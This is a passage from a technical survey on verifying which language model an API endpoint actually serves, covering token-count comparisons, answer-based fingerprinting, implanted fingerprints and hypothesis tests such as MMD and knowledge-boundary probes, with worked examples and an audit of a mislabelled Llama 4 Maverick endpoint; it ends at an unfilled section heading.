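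Unrelated models' token counts can differ by nearly the same amount on every prompt in a small set of short ones. On August 23, 2026, three days before Z.ai confirmed that it had built the anonymous model Ox Alpha, Xi compared Ox Alpha's token counts with those of known models. On three short prompts, five of the known models differed from Ox Alpha by a constant or nearly constant amount, but three of those five were unrelated to Z.ai. On a larger set that included long English and Chinese texts, the differences for those three varied, with Step 3.7 Flash's ranging from 69 to 77 tokens. Only the differences for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 stayed constant, at exactly 75 tokens.

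GLM-5.3-Flash, the model behind Ox Alpha, has a new architecture but the same tokenizer as GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, so the counts could not distinguish the three models. When Xi later sent four of the same texts to the public version of GLM-5.3-Flash, each count was exactly 75 lower than Ox Alpha's, so the anonymous version probably had about 75 tokens of hidden instructions. Xi kept dated logs, but publishing a timestamped prediction before the reveal would have been stronger evidence.

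### The August 2026 holdout study

Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, tested whether token counts can show that two models belong to the same family. Chen used 24 pairs of endpoints on OpenRouter, labelled same-family or different-family by their public names, and developed the test on 12 pairs before checking it on the other 12, the holdout set. Each set had six pairs of each kind. Chen sent 30 texts, including English, Chinese, code and emoji, to both endpoints of every pair three times, for 4,320 calls.

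A pair's score is the share of texts that show the pair's most common difference in token counts. In the invented example, endpoint A would score 1 and endpoint B one third. In the development set, average scores ranged from 0.79 to 1.00 for same-family pairs and from 0.27 to 0.53 for different-family pairs. Chen set the threshold at 0.725 before testing the holdout set.

The separation was no longer perfect on the holdout pairs. Only six of the 12 returned enough counts to score. The test classified both different-family pairs correctly but recognised only two of the four same-family pairs. It missed Qwen3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B, which scored 0.54, and the dated versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro, which scored 0.43. The undated listings of those DeepSeek models had scored 0.79 during development. With so few pairs, the error rates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the share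 of same-family pairs that the test recognises is 15% to 85%.

Chen concludes that a high score is good evidence that two endpoints share a tokenization stack, meaning the tokenizer and the way the server wraps and counts requests. But token counts alone aren't a sufficient test of family, because two members of one family can have different stacks. The experiment can't show whether the tokenizer, the template, hidden text or the routing caused the two misses.

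Auditors often have an easier question than Chen's because they are checking an endpoint that claims to serve exactly the same model as a trusted reference. The two should then share a tokenizer, so an irregular difference in token counts is more suspicious. The holdout study did not test this case because every pair consisted of two different models.

### Missing, hidden and forged tokens

Half of Chen's holdout pairs were unusable for reasons unrelated to their tokenizers. Three ran into rate limits, one had no host that fitted the account's data policy, and two involved Gemini models whose responses lacked token counts. The holdout calls produced 189 failed requests and 157 successful answers without a prompt-token count. Software that read a missing count as zero would report a mismatch where nothing had been measured, so Chen recorded such results as uninformative and required valid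 counts from both endpoints for at least 80% of the texts.

Auditors can prevent some of these gaps. OpenAI includes token counts with a streamed answer only if the caller asks for them, and it sends them in a final chunk that can be lost if the connection drops. Anthropic counts new input tokens separately from tokens it writes to or reads from a cache, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of AI governance tools. An auditor who reads only the count of new tokens would see it fall when a repeated prompt hits the cache, even though the text and tokenizer are the same.

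*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the token counts reported by 75 open-weight endpoints on OpenRouter with counts computed from each model's official chat template. The counts differed at 44% of the endpoints, though some of these reported fewer tokens than expected or gave varying counts. Nine endpoints had a constant surplus of between 1 and 25 tokens, a sign that hidden text had been added. Such a surplus does not show whether the provider has substituted the model.

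Hidden text can greatly increase the input token count. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked models "What is today's date?" through OpenRouter. The question was billed as 12 input tokens for GPT-4o and 1,247 for Grok 4.7. Tokenizer differences are too small to explain that gap, so nearly all the extra tokens must be hidden text. GPT-5.5 and four other models gave the correct date with no extra tokens billed, so a count without extra tokens doesn't rule out hidden text.

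A user's system prompt sometimes replaces the provider's default one. One Kimi K2.5 endpoint billed 19 more tokens than other hosts of the same model. When Parikh added a system prompt, the difference fell to one token, probably because the new prompt replaced a default one.

Forging the counts is also easy. Xi simulated a relay that served a Kimi model but reported GLM-5.3's token counts. The relay passed the count test for GLM-5.3, and only its answers, which named Kimi and its developer Moonshot, revealed the substitution. A real relay could hide that with a system prompt. It could also obtain convincing counts easily, since anyone can run an open-weight model's tokenizer, and Anthropic offers a service that counts a prompt's tokens before the customer runs the model. Token counts are therefore most useful for catching configuration mistakes and providers who don't bother to forge them.

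### The endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick

On October 2, 2026, Parikh audited 96 endpoints on OpenRouter by comparing their one-word answers to everyday questions with those of 94 known models. For 92 endpoints, the closest match was the advertised model. The clearest exception was advertised as Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick, but its answers were closest to those of Google's Gemma 4 31B, and Maverick ranked 91st of the 94 candidates. The result was the same four days later, with or without a system prompt.

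Parikh then sent the endpoint three messages, three times each, and compared the billed input tokens with those from other providers:

| Message | Suspect endpoint | Gemma 4 31B | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about today's date | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Request to quote any earlier instructions | 43 | 43 | 40 |
| Question about the model's name and maker | 24 | 24 | 21 |

The counts match Gemma's exactly. They exceed Maverick's by 5, 3 and 3 tokens, which a fixed hidden prompt in front of Maverick would not explain, because it would add the same number each time. Two of the endpoint's three replies also gave the model's name as Gemma 4, from Google DeepMind, while every reply from two other Maverick hosts gave Llama and Meta.

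Each piece of evidence would be weaker alone. Three short messages can match by coincidence, as Xi's comparison showed. A surplus of a few tokens is usually harmless, and 15 of the 19 endpoints in the audit that billed more than other hosts of the same model still answered like the model they claimed to serve. Models also often misidentify themselves. But a hidden prompt that changed the answers would probably not also reproduce Gemma's token counts, and a coincidence in the counts would not make Maverick answer like Gemma.

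Parikh reported the finding to the provider and to OpenRouter on October 14, when the endpoint was still billing Gemma's token counts. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official 8-bit release of Llama 4 Maverick, but did not address the counts. On October 15 OpenRouter matched Parikh's requests to that endpoint in its own records and reproduced the counts. By October 20 the endpoint was no longer in OpenRouter's listings, and requests to it returned a "not found" error.

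The evidence strongly suggests that the endpoint was serving Gemma 4, but it doesn't show whether the provider did this deliberately. Parikh doesn't report who removed the listing or why. Other customers were probably affected. On the day of the audit, Parikh sent ten requests for Maverick without choosing a provider, and four came back with this endpoint's token counts.

In another mismatch from the same audit, an endpoint on Mistral's own API, sold as Mistral Small 3.2, answered more like the later Mistral Small 2603. Token counts could not distinguish the two models because they share a tokenizer and template, so Mistral bills the same number of tokens for both. Parikh left the case unresolved.

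### What caching reveals about architecture

Many APIs also report how many prompt tokens came from a cache. This number is weak evidence of which model is running, because it depends on the provider's caching rules, recent requests and which account a relay uses. It can still help explain other measurements. From the second request onwards, 1,152 of Grok 4.7's input tokens came from the cache, which shows that most of its hidden text was the same each time. Gu and colleagues could tell from DeepSeek's reported counts that their prompts had hit the cache, although they found no significant difference in response times.

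Gu and colleagues also used caching to learn about the architecture of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. OpenAI had not published the model's architecture. The team reasoned as follows:

1. In a decoder-only model, each token draws only on the tokens before it. The computation for the start of a text doesn't depend on how the text ends, so a server can reuse it for another text with the same start.
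2. In an encoder, every token draws on all the others. If the ending changes, the server has to redo the whole computation.
3. The team sent prompts of 5,000 tokens that shared their first 95% but had different endings. Responses tended to be faster when the server had already processed the same start.
4. The returned numbers changed with the ending, so the server was not simply sending back a stored result.

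They concluded that the model is decoder-only, assuming it is a transformer, the standard design for language models. The evidence came from response times, not reported token counts, and they had to send each prompt 25 times to detect the effect. OpenAI now keeps customers' caches separate, but a customer could still make the same inference using only their own cache.

The same method would reveal little about a chat model, because nearly all chat models are decoder-only.

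## Identifying a model from its answers to chosen prompts

A relay can report the advertised model's token counts without running that model. Copying its answers is much harder, because a relay that can answer any new question the way an expensive model would is probably running that model or something close to it. An auditor can use this to attribute an endpoint to a known model:

1. List the candidate models and choose a set of probes.
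2. Send each probe to every candidate several times, through endpoints the auditor trusts, and store how often each answer comes back.
3. Send the same probes to the suspect endpoint, using the same temperature and reasoning setting if the API allows it.
4. Calculate how well each candidate's stored answers fit the new ones.
5. Name the candidate that fits best, or answer "unknown" if none fits well enough.

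### What makes a good probe

*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) says that different models should answer a probe differently, and that any one model should answer it in much the same way each time, even if the system prompt or sampling settings change. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) gives an example of a prompt that fails the first requirement, a question about who won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics, which gets nearly the same answer from every model. Its example for the second is a request for a romantic poem, which can get very different answers from the same model.

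A probe should also be cheap, because the auditor has to repeat it, and it should look ordinary, so that the provider can't easily block it or send it to a different model.

LLMmap, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, was an early tool of this kind. Pasquini and colleagues started with about 50 prompts and used a step-by-step search to find eight that worked well together. The prompts included questions about the model itself, harmful requests, ethical questions and sentences that mix several languages. "Who created you?" was one of the most useful, even though models often answer it incorrectly. For example, Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4, while the Phi-3-medium models correctly identified themselves as Phi. Identity questions can therefore help identify a model even when the answers are false, as long as each model tends to give its own false answer.

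To train the tool, the team simulated 75 applications for each of 42 model versions. The applications had different system prompts and sampling settings, and some added retrieved documents or asked the model to reason step by step. A small neural network learned to recognise the model from its answers to eight probes. On applications with settings it had not seen, the network identified the right version 95.3% of the time. With only the first three probes, accuracy was about 90%.

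LLMmap's weakness was that its probes looked unusual. Pasquini and colleagues simulated an application that replaced any answer containing a model name or a standard refusal. This cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half, although switching to other kinds of probes restored most of it. Li and colleagues later ran LLMmap's eight probes through commercial-style filters. One filter flagged three as prompt injection, and another flagged four as attempts to bypass safety rules. A third, which checks whether a question fits the service's subject, rejected 133 of 144 combinations of probe and service.

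### Comparing one-word answers

Everyday questions with one-word answers are much less conspicuous. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models on OpenRouter to do ten simple tasks, such as naming a random number, a favourite colour or a city. Each task came in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, and most models answered each of the resulting 40 questions 30 times at a temperature of 1. The study collected about 326,000 answers for $34.44.

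Language models are bad at choosing at random, and their biases differ. Asked for a number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o mostly chose 42, 37 or 57, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times. Across all questions and models, a model's most common answer to a question typically made up 71% of its answers.

Bruckner compares two models' answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If a fraction pᵢ of the first model's answers and qᵢ of the second's are answer i, and mᵢ is the average of the two, then

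JSD = ½ Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. In this invented example, an auditor asks a trusted reference and two endpoints for a random number, and only four numbers ever come back:

| Answer | Reference | Endpoint A | Endpoint B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 70% | 50% | 10% |
| 37 | 20% | 20% | 0% |
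| 57 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 73 | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Averaging the reference and endpoint B gives 40%, 10%, 10% and 40%. The first sum, for the reference, is

0.7 × log₂(0.7 / 0.4) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 / 0.1) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.1) ≈ 0.565 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.765

The second sum, for endpoint B, is

0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.4) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.1) + 0.8 × log₂(0.8 / 0.4) = −0.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 0.6

An answer that never occurs adds nothing to its sum. The divergence is half of 0.765 plus half of 0.6, or about 0.68. The same calculation for endpoint A gives about 0.11.

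To judge these numbers, the auditor needs to know how much two sets of answers from the same model differ. Bruckner split each model's answers into two halves and found that, for a single question, the median divergence was 0.075 between halves from the same model and 0.489 between halves from different models. Endpoint B's divergence from the reference is 0.68, above the median for different models, so it probably serves something other than the reference model. Endpoint A is slightly above the same-model median, but half of all same-model comparisons are also above it, so its answers are consistent with the reference model.

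These baselines apply only to samples of about the same size, because small samples differ more by chance. Most of Bruckner's halves had 15 answers to each question. An auditor who collects a different number of answers should sample the reference twice and calculate a new baseline.

One question is also too few to judge reliably whether a model is genuine. Bruckner measured errors at the threshold where the test wrongly rejects genuine models as often as it wrongly accepts different ones. Both error rates were 23.3% with one question, 10.6% with eight questions (about 120 one-word answers), and 7.3% with all 40.

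A reference from another provider makes an endpoint look more suspicious, even if the endpoint serves the advertised model. When Bruckner averaged the divergence over all the questions, the median was 0.140 between two halves of the same model's answers, 0.227 between two providers of the same model and 0.463 between different models.

### Using each answer more efficiently

The Jensen–Shannon method needs repeated answers to estimate a distribution for the suspect endpoint. Parikh, whose audit caught the endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick, used a method that can work with a single answer to each question. It calculates how likely each candidate would be to give the answers that came back, using the logarithm of

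(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1 × V)

Here n is how many times the candidate gave that answer when the auditor built its profile, N is how many times the candidate answered the question, and V is the number of different answers seen from all models, plus one. The auditor adds up the logarithms for all the answers and picks the candidate with the highest total.

Asked to "Name a smell", an endpoint might answer "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground. In an invented set of profiles with V = 10, model A gave this answer five times out of eight and model B gave it none of eight times. The formula gives 5.1 / 9 ≈ 0.57 for A and 0.1 / 9 ≈ 0.011 for B, so the answer is 51 times as likely to come from A as from B if both models were equally likely beforehand. Adding 0.1 to each count keeps a single unexpected answer from ruling B out.

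Parikh tested this on 94 models, using answers that were not in the profiles. Random guessing would be right 1.1% of the time.

| Number of questions | Accuracy with one answer each | Accuracy with two answers each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% | 41.5% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 68.0% |
| 20 | 78.2% | 90.7% |
| 40 | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| 96 | 98.4% | 98.7% |

Parikh also compared scoring methods on the 66 questions that every model had answered eight times. With one answer to each of 40 questions, the likelihood score identified 92% of models, counting how often the endpoint gave a model's most common answer identified 76%, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence identified 65%. The divergence does badly here because a single answer gives very little information about a distribution.

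Ten carefully selected questions, asked twice each, identified 81.1% of models, compared with 67.5% for ten random ones. When Parikh repeated the selection on the other half of the data, only four of the ten questions were chosen again (bird, dessert, landmark and reptile). Many questions seem to give similar information, so an auditor could probably write new ones if a provider learned to recognise the published list.

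In a blinded test, Parikh sent the questions to ten code-named models on another host, DeepInfra. The method identified all ten using the full set of questions and eight using the best 20. With only ten models, the 95% confidence interval for the perfect score runs from 69% to 100%. Some of the reference answers may have come from DeepInfra too, because OpenRouter uses it as a provider.

### Asking for a long random sequence

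An auditor can also ask for many random choices in one request. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *One Sequence Is Enough*, asked models for 294 whole numbers between 1 and 355, chosen by instinct and without tools. They collected 5,036 answers from 51 models and trained a classifier on most of the answers. The classifier identified the model 92.7% of the time from one answer and 96.1% of the time from two. When they trained and tested it on only the first 32 numbers of each answer, accuracy was about 50%.

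Most of the identifying information is in simple statistics, such as how often a model picks each number or final digit. A small neural network that used only these statistics identified the model correctly 91.3% of the time. The full classifier, which also models how each number depends on the earlier ones, identified 11 more of the 756 test answers correctly. In 37 of its 55 errors, it chose another model from the correct family.

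The experiment is weaker evidence of how the method would perform in a real audit than its accuracy suggests. Meng and colleagues collected the answers through several interfaces and did not control the system prompts, sampling settings or reasoning modes. If most of one model's answers came through a single interface, the classifier could have learned to recognize the interface as well as the model.

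Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026), in *FLIPS*, used random sequences for the harder task of recognising a specific instance, meaning a model together with its number format, system prompt and temperature. They argue that regulators need this because the same model can be safe under one system prompt and harmful under another. Their benchmark contains 237 instances built from 25 open-weight models.

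Each request is for 500 symbols chosen at random from two words, such as "car" and "sun". Software turns the answer into zeros and ones and calculates statistics such as the longest run of one symbol and how often the sequence switches between the two. Many of the statistics come from a test suite for random number generators published by NIST, the US standards agency. A classifier then matches the statistics to an instance. This works because models rarely give the two words similar probabilities. For most pairs of words, the probabilities were within a factor of two of each other at less than a quarter of the steps.

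The abstract of *FLIPS* reports an accuracy of 96%, or 90% when some instances are missing from the training data, but a data leak made these figures wrong. According to the paper's erratum, some statistics are undefined for some sequences, and the original code replaced them with the average for the instance that produced the sequence, calculated before splitting the data into training and test sets. The filled-in values therefore revealed the correct instance. Without the leak, the original method's accuracy with eight requests fell from 96.2% to 24.6%.

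After Richardeau and colleagues redesigned the method, its accuracy was 60.1% with eight requests and 76.6% with 32, compared with about 0.4% for random guessing. LLMmap, retrained to recognise the same instances, reached at most 33.4%. The comparison favours the redesigned method because it had about 300 training sequences per instance, while LLMmap had 40 training samples.

Most of the remaining errors were in identifying the configuration. The method misidentified the underlying model 1% as often as random guessing would, but the system prompt 25% as often. It recognised 8-bit versions less often than 4-bit ones (60.7% against 86.6%), which fits the idea that stronger quantization changes a model's answers more.

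### When a long system prompt shapes the answers

Many services put a long system prompt ahead of the user's question, and some refuse questions outside their subject. AdaptPrint deals with this by writing new probes for each service:

1. A separate language model writes a question about the service's subject. The question should lead to one fairly predictable line of reasoning, but not be so easy that every model answers it identically.
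2. The auditor sends the question to the service and to every candidate and compares the answers.
3. The auditor gives each candidate the beginning of the service's answer and asks it to continue. The continuation should resemble the rest of the real answer if the candidate is the right model.
4. The separate model writes a follow-up question based on the service's answer. The service and the candidates all answer it with the earlier exchange in view.
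5. The software scores each pair of answers for similar meaning and for shared sequences of words, and adds up the scores.

The third and fourth steps give the candidates some of the context that the hidden system prompt created. Li and colleagues tested 12 models under 18 system prompts, with 27 candidates. With three starting questions, AdaptPrint ranked the right model first in 80.6% of cases and in the top three in 90.3%. The best of the older methods ranked it first in 48.1% of cases, and LLMmap did so in 36.6%. Auditing a service cost about $0.04 on average.

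Much of that gap came from the reference data. When Li and colleagues cut the list to 12 candidates and also gave the older methods reference answers under the other system prompts, the best of them reached 78.2%, compared with 87.0% for AdaptPrint. An auditor who can collect references under many system prompts therefore gains less from writing new probes.

AdaptPrint's questions were also harder to filter, with only 3 of 54 rejected as off-topic. But comparing free text can cause errors. The tool often missed Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 because that model writes much longer answers than the others, which lowers the share of word sequences that two answers have in common.

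### When the model isn't on the list

Most of the accuracy figures above come from tests in which the right model was always among the candidates. A real endpoint may serve a model that isn't on the list, such as Hunter Alpha. Parikh warns that the one-word method assigns an unseen model to its nearest relative and hasn't tested a way to reject such models. Meng and colleagues' classifier has the same limitation.

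One version of LLMmap turns a model's answers to eight prompts into a list of numbers, its signature, and finds the nearest signature in a database. An auditor can add a model to the database without retraining the network, and LLMmap identified models added this way 81.2% of the time. A separate classifier judged whether a model was missing from the database, with just over 82% accuracy.

Instances that a classifier has never seen can be hard to detect. In Richardeau and colleagues' tests, 9.6% of the samples came from such instances. The classifier flagged 41.1% of these samples as unseen, but only 22.9% of all the samples it flagged were actually unseen. Most of the unseen instances differed from a known one in only one respect, such as the temperature, and detection improved when they differed in at least two. An auditor who only wants to know whether the model itself is new should therefore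 have an easier task.

AdaptPrint accepts the best-scoring candidate only if its lead over the runner-up is large enough, because scores vary too much between services for a single minimum score to work. With a threshold of 0.0125, for example, it would accept a best score of 0.64 if the runner-up had 0.60, but would return "none of these" if the runner-up had 0.63. Li and colleagues found that a higher threshold catches more unknown models but also rejects more correct matches. The rule can also fail when the list contains two near-identical models, because both may score highly and leave a small gap even though one of them is the right model. In that case an auditor can report both names.

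### Why further training shows up in the answers

Further training hardly affects a model's speed, but it can clearly change the answers.

Deep Cogito, for example, trained Cogito v2.1 from the base version of DeepSeek V3, so the two models share an architecture. In Bruckner's data, Cogito's closest matches were three DeepSeek checkpoints, at distances of 0.268 to 0.308. That is about twice the typical distance between two halves of one model's answers (0.140) and well below the distance between different models (0.463). Cogito's answers therefore reflect both its further training and the ancestor it shares with the DeepSeek models. Some of the difference may come from hosting, since two providers of the same model are typically 0.227 apart.

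A model's ancestry can be harder to detect after heavier changes. NVIDIA built Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super from a Llama model, but its answers were closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama. This can't be attributed to training alone, because NVIDIA also reduced the model from 70 to 49 billion parameters. Across all of Bruckner's models, the nearest neighbour belonged to the same family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

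LLMmap's hardest case was also a pair with the same architecture, Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct and a further-trained version of it, Smaug-Llama-3-70B. It often confused the two but still identified the Llama model about 85% of the time and Smaug about 92% of the time.

After light further training, a model may still answer much like the original. Li and colleagues tested two versions of Llama 3.1 8B that other developers had adapted with LoRA, a light form of training that is also hard to detect by tracking log-probabilities. Neither version was on the list of candidates, and AdaptPrint ranked the original Llama model first in 8 of 12 tests. This result is useful to a developer looking for copies of its model, but a customer checking whether an endpoint serves the original would miss the change.

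The choice of probes also affects how sensitive a method is to small changes in a model. Richardeau and colleagues tried LLMmap on models whose developers had edited the weights to stop them refusing harmful requests. LLMmap, which aims to ignore small changes, generally identified the edited models as the originals. The random-sequence method recognised them as separate instances 75.4% of the time.

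### Fingerprints that owners implant

The fingerprints described so far are natural, meaning nobody added them deliberately. An auditor can use them without help from the model's developer, but a match identifies only the closest candidate.

A developer can instead train a secret mark into a model before sharing it. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the owner trains the model to give unusual answers to secret questions. For example, a marked model might say "Deutsch" instead of "German" when asked for the official language of Germany. To find such an answer, the method sorts the possible next tokens by probability, skips the most likely ones, which together account for 80% of the total, and picks one of the next three at random. The answer is unusual enough to serve as a mark, but sensible enough that learning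 it barely affects the model. The paper reports adding 24,576 of these question-and-answer pairs to Llama 3.1 8B without a significant loss in benchmark performance.

An owner needs many pairs because each one may work only once. After the owner uses a question to prove a case, the company hosting the model has seen it and can block it. An owner who shares the model with several companies can also give each copy its own pairs, to tell whose copy has turned up elsewhere.

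Implanted marks allow a calculation of how likely a false accusation is. Suppose the owner asks M secret questions and claims the model if more than m answers match. If the owner picked each answer at random from k options and kept the choice secret, the probability of accusing an unrelated model is at most

exp(−(2 / M) × (m − M / k)²)

With 100 questions, three options each and a threshold of 60 matches, this is about 0.0000007, or less than one in a million.

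Enough matches are therefore strong evidence that the endpoint's model descends from the marked copy, as long as the questions stayed secret. They don't show that the model is unchanged, because the marks are designed to survive further training. So a customer can't use matches to tell whether a relay has degraded a model, and wouldn't normally have the secret questions.

### Prompts optimised for one model

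A third approach is TRAP, which Gubri and colleagues published in 2024. As Meng and colleagues describe it, TRAP uses a reference model's weights to construct adversarial prompts, optimised to make that model respond in a particular way. The model needs no special training, so an auditor can construct the prompts after its release. But the auditor needs access to the weights, which rules out most proprietary models unless the developer helps.

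Richardeau and colleagues call such probes targeted because each one is meant to recognise one model. A match is evidence that the endpoint serves that model or a close relative. Without a match, the auditor still doesn't know which model is answering. One-word questions are untargeted, so an auditor can use the same set to compare an endpoint with every model on a list.

Bruckner argues that optimised prompts are also easier for a provider to recognise and treat differently, because they look unusual. An auditor can replace an everyday question by rewording it or writing another, but has to run the optimisation again to replace an optimised prompt. Bruckner has not yet tested how much a question's wording changes the results.

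## Testing whether an endpoint serves the claimed model or has changed

Most buyers only need to check whether an endpoint serves the model the provider named, not pick a model out of a long list. Others have built a product on an endpoint and want to know whether it still behaves as it did last month. A statistical test can answer either yes-or-no question with a known risk of error.

### The null hypothesis and the two errors

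The null hypothesis is that the endpoint answers a chosen set of prompts with the same probabilities as the reference. For change detection, the reference is the same endpoint at an earlier date. The auditor collects answers from both and calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below a threshold α, chosen in advance and often set at 0.05.

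A false positive is a rejection when the endpoint serves the claimed model, and α limits how often this happens. A false negative is a failure to reject when the endpoint differs from the claimed model. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects when there is a difference, and it rises with the number of answers and the size of the difference.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) treats the false-positive rate as the main safety measure, because a false accusation can seriously harm an honest provider. False accusations can also be common. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 endpoints serve the wrong model, and that a test with α = 0.05 has 80% power. The auditor catches 40 dishonest endpoints but also accuses about 48 of the 950 honest ones, so more than half the accusations are wrong. With α = 0.01 and enough extra requests to keep the same power, about one accusation in five is wrong.

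Frequent monitoring produces more false alarms. An auditor who tests an unchanged endpoint every hour at α = 0.05 gets about 438 of them a year. Repeating a test after an alarm removes most false alarms due to chance, but it doesn't help if the endpoint and the reference use different settings, because that difference will show up in every test.

### Comparing whole completions

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a test for ordinary text. Counting how often each answer comes back works for one-word questions, but a model that writes 50 tokens at a temperature of 1 may never produce the same completion twice. Their test therefore measures how similar two completions are, by counting the positions at which they have the same token. This count is called a Hamming kernel:

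k(y, y′) = number of positions i where yᵢ = y′ᵢ

The test then estimates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between the two sources of text:

MMD = (average k within the reference's completions) + (average k within the endpoint's completions) − 2 × (average k between the two)

If both sets come from the same model, two completions from different sets should match about as often as two from the same set, so the result should be close to zero.

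In this invented example, an auditor asks for a three-word description of the weather, and each word is one token:

| Reference | Endpoint |
|---|---|
| mild and sunny | cold and wet |
| mild and cloudy | cold with rain |
| warm and sunny | cold and grey |

The three pairs of reference answers match at 2, 2 and 1 positions, an average of 1.67. The three pairs of endpoint answers match at 1, 2 and 1 positions, an average of 1.33. The nine pairs of one reference answer and one endpoint answer match six times in total, always on "and", for an average of 0.67. The MMD is 1.67 + 1.33 − 2 × 0.67 ≈ 1.67.

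The auditor can judge that number with a permutation test, which log-probability tracking also uses. There are 20 ways to divide the six answers into two groups of three. Only the original division and the same division with the groups swapped give an MMD as high as 1.67, so the p-value is 2/20 = 0.1. Three answers from each side can never give a p-value below 0.05, however different the models are. Ten from each side give 184,756 possible divisions, which allows much smaller p-values.

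A real audit uses many prompts and compares only completions of the same prompt. Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage in one of five languages. With an average of ten completions per prompt, or 250 in total, their test had a median power of 77.4% against models they had quantized or watermarked, so a typical altered model would pass nearly one audit in four.

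The test had much less power to distinguish 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. This matters little to most buyers, because 16-bit serving is normal. When Gao and colleagues tested commercial endpoints, they rejected an endpoint only if it differed from both a 32-bit and a 16-bit copy of the model. That rule controls the false-positive rate but reduces the test's power somewhat.

A small amount of further training was often detectable. The team trained Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples of computer code and compared it with the original on the Wikipedia prompts. After one pass through the data, or 42 training steps, the test's power was above 50%.

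Detecting a different model is usually easier still. Models with different tokenizers cut text into different tokens, so the team compared completions character by character, which lowers the test's power. The test still detected swaps among 13 models 100% of the time, except for pairs within the Llama family. It missed the swap between Llama-3.1 8B and Llama-3.1 70B a quarter of the time. The 70B model is almost nine times the size of the 8B model, so on known hardware an auditor could probably distinguish them easily by speed.

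The test measures how far apart two models are, as well as whether they differ. Models from the same family were generally closer to each other than models of similar size from different developers, which suggests that training data shapes the answers more than size does.

### Facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

The Hamming test needs many completions, and ordinary changes in settings can alter free text. Fang and colleagues use a narrower signal, facts that a model recalls consistently but other models often don't. Their method, Knowledge-Boundary Fingerprinting (KBF), compares an endpoint's answers with those of the developer's official API. The answers don't have to be correct. If the official model always gives 140 °C as the boiling point of a compound that boils at 126 °C, the wrong answer is a useful probe because another model is unlikely to make the same mistake.

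The facts have to be obscure, but not too obscure. Fang and colleagues compared three kinds of fact on four models:

| Facts | How often the model repeated its own recorded answer | How often other models gave that answer |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Consistently | 78% to 96% |
| Near the edge of its knowledge | 84% to 93% | 44% to 79% |
| Too obscure | 39% to 45% | Varied |

Common facts don't distinguish models well, and for very obscure facts the model doesn't even agree with itself.

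KBF has three stages:

1. **Generate probes.** The auditor asks the official endpoint to propose numerical facts in 15 subject areas, such as boiling points, drug half-lives and the release years of programming languages. Software turns each one into a short prompt, such as "The boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane at 1 atm is __ °C." It usually drops facts on which a small, cheap model gives the same answer. It then asks the official endpoint again with different settings, and keeps only facts for which all the answers agree. Boiling points may differ by up to 3 °C and half-lives by 10%, but release years must match exactly.
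2. **Calibrate.** The auditor sends the surviving probes to the official endpoint once more and counts how often it disagrees with its own recorded answers. From this count, the auditor calculates an upper limit on the model's normal rate of disagreement.
3. **Audit.** The auditor sends the same probes to the suspect endpoint, counts the mismatches, and tests whether there are more than that upper limit would explain.

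For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Fang and colleagues kept 224 probes, and the official endpoint disagreed with itself on 1.3% of them, or 3. The true rate of disagreement could be higher than 1.3%, because three events are too few to estimate it precisely. KBF therefore uses a 99% upper confidence bound, p₀, the rate at which there would be only a 1% chance of seeing three or fewer disagreements:

P(X ≤ 3) = 0.01, where X follows a binomial distribution with 224 trials and probability p₀

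The solution is p₀ ≈ 4.4%. An honest endpoint with that rate would give about 10 mismatches on average. If all 224 of the suspect's answers are readable, the p-value for k mismatches is the probability that X is at least k:

| Mismatches | Share of probes | p-value | Result at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5.4% | 0.29 | Pass |
| 15 | 6.7% | 0.073 | Pass |
| 16 | 7.1% | 0.041 | Reject |
| 30 | 13.4% | less than 1 in 10 million | Reject |

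Using the upper bound instead of the measured 1.3% raises the number of mismatches needed to reject from seven to 16, which protects honest providers but lets small differences pass. The p-values also assume that mismatches are independent, but Fang and colleagues send the probes in batches of ten, so one disturbed request could affect several answers.

The team tested KBF on 16 endpoints from eight model families, with each endpoint taking a turn as the claimed model. KBF detected all 155 substitutions that the team counted as economically relevant, meaning the substitute was in the same price tier as the claimed model or a cheaper one. Twelve of these were between models of the same family. KBF raised no false alarms in 16 tests of an endpoint against itself, or in 28 more with new probes in September 2026. If those 44 tests were independent, the true false-positive rate could still be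 as high as about 6.6%, so they don't show that false alarms are very rare.

KBF was weaker at detecting substitutes from a higher price tier, missing 13 of 85. In ten of those misses, a provider claimed to serve GPT-4.1-nano. A stronger model probably knows most of what a small one knows, so it gives many of the same answers. A buyer who gets a better model than they paid for has less reason to complain, but a researcher who needs the exact model would want to know.

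#### When only some requests go to another model

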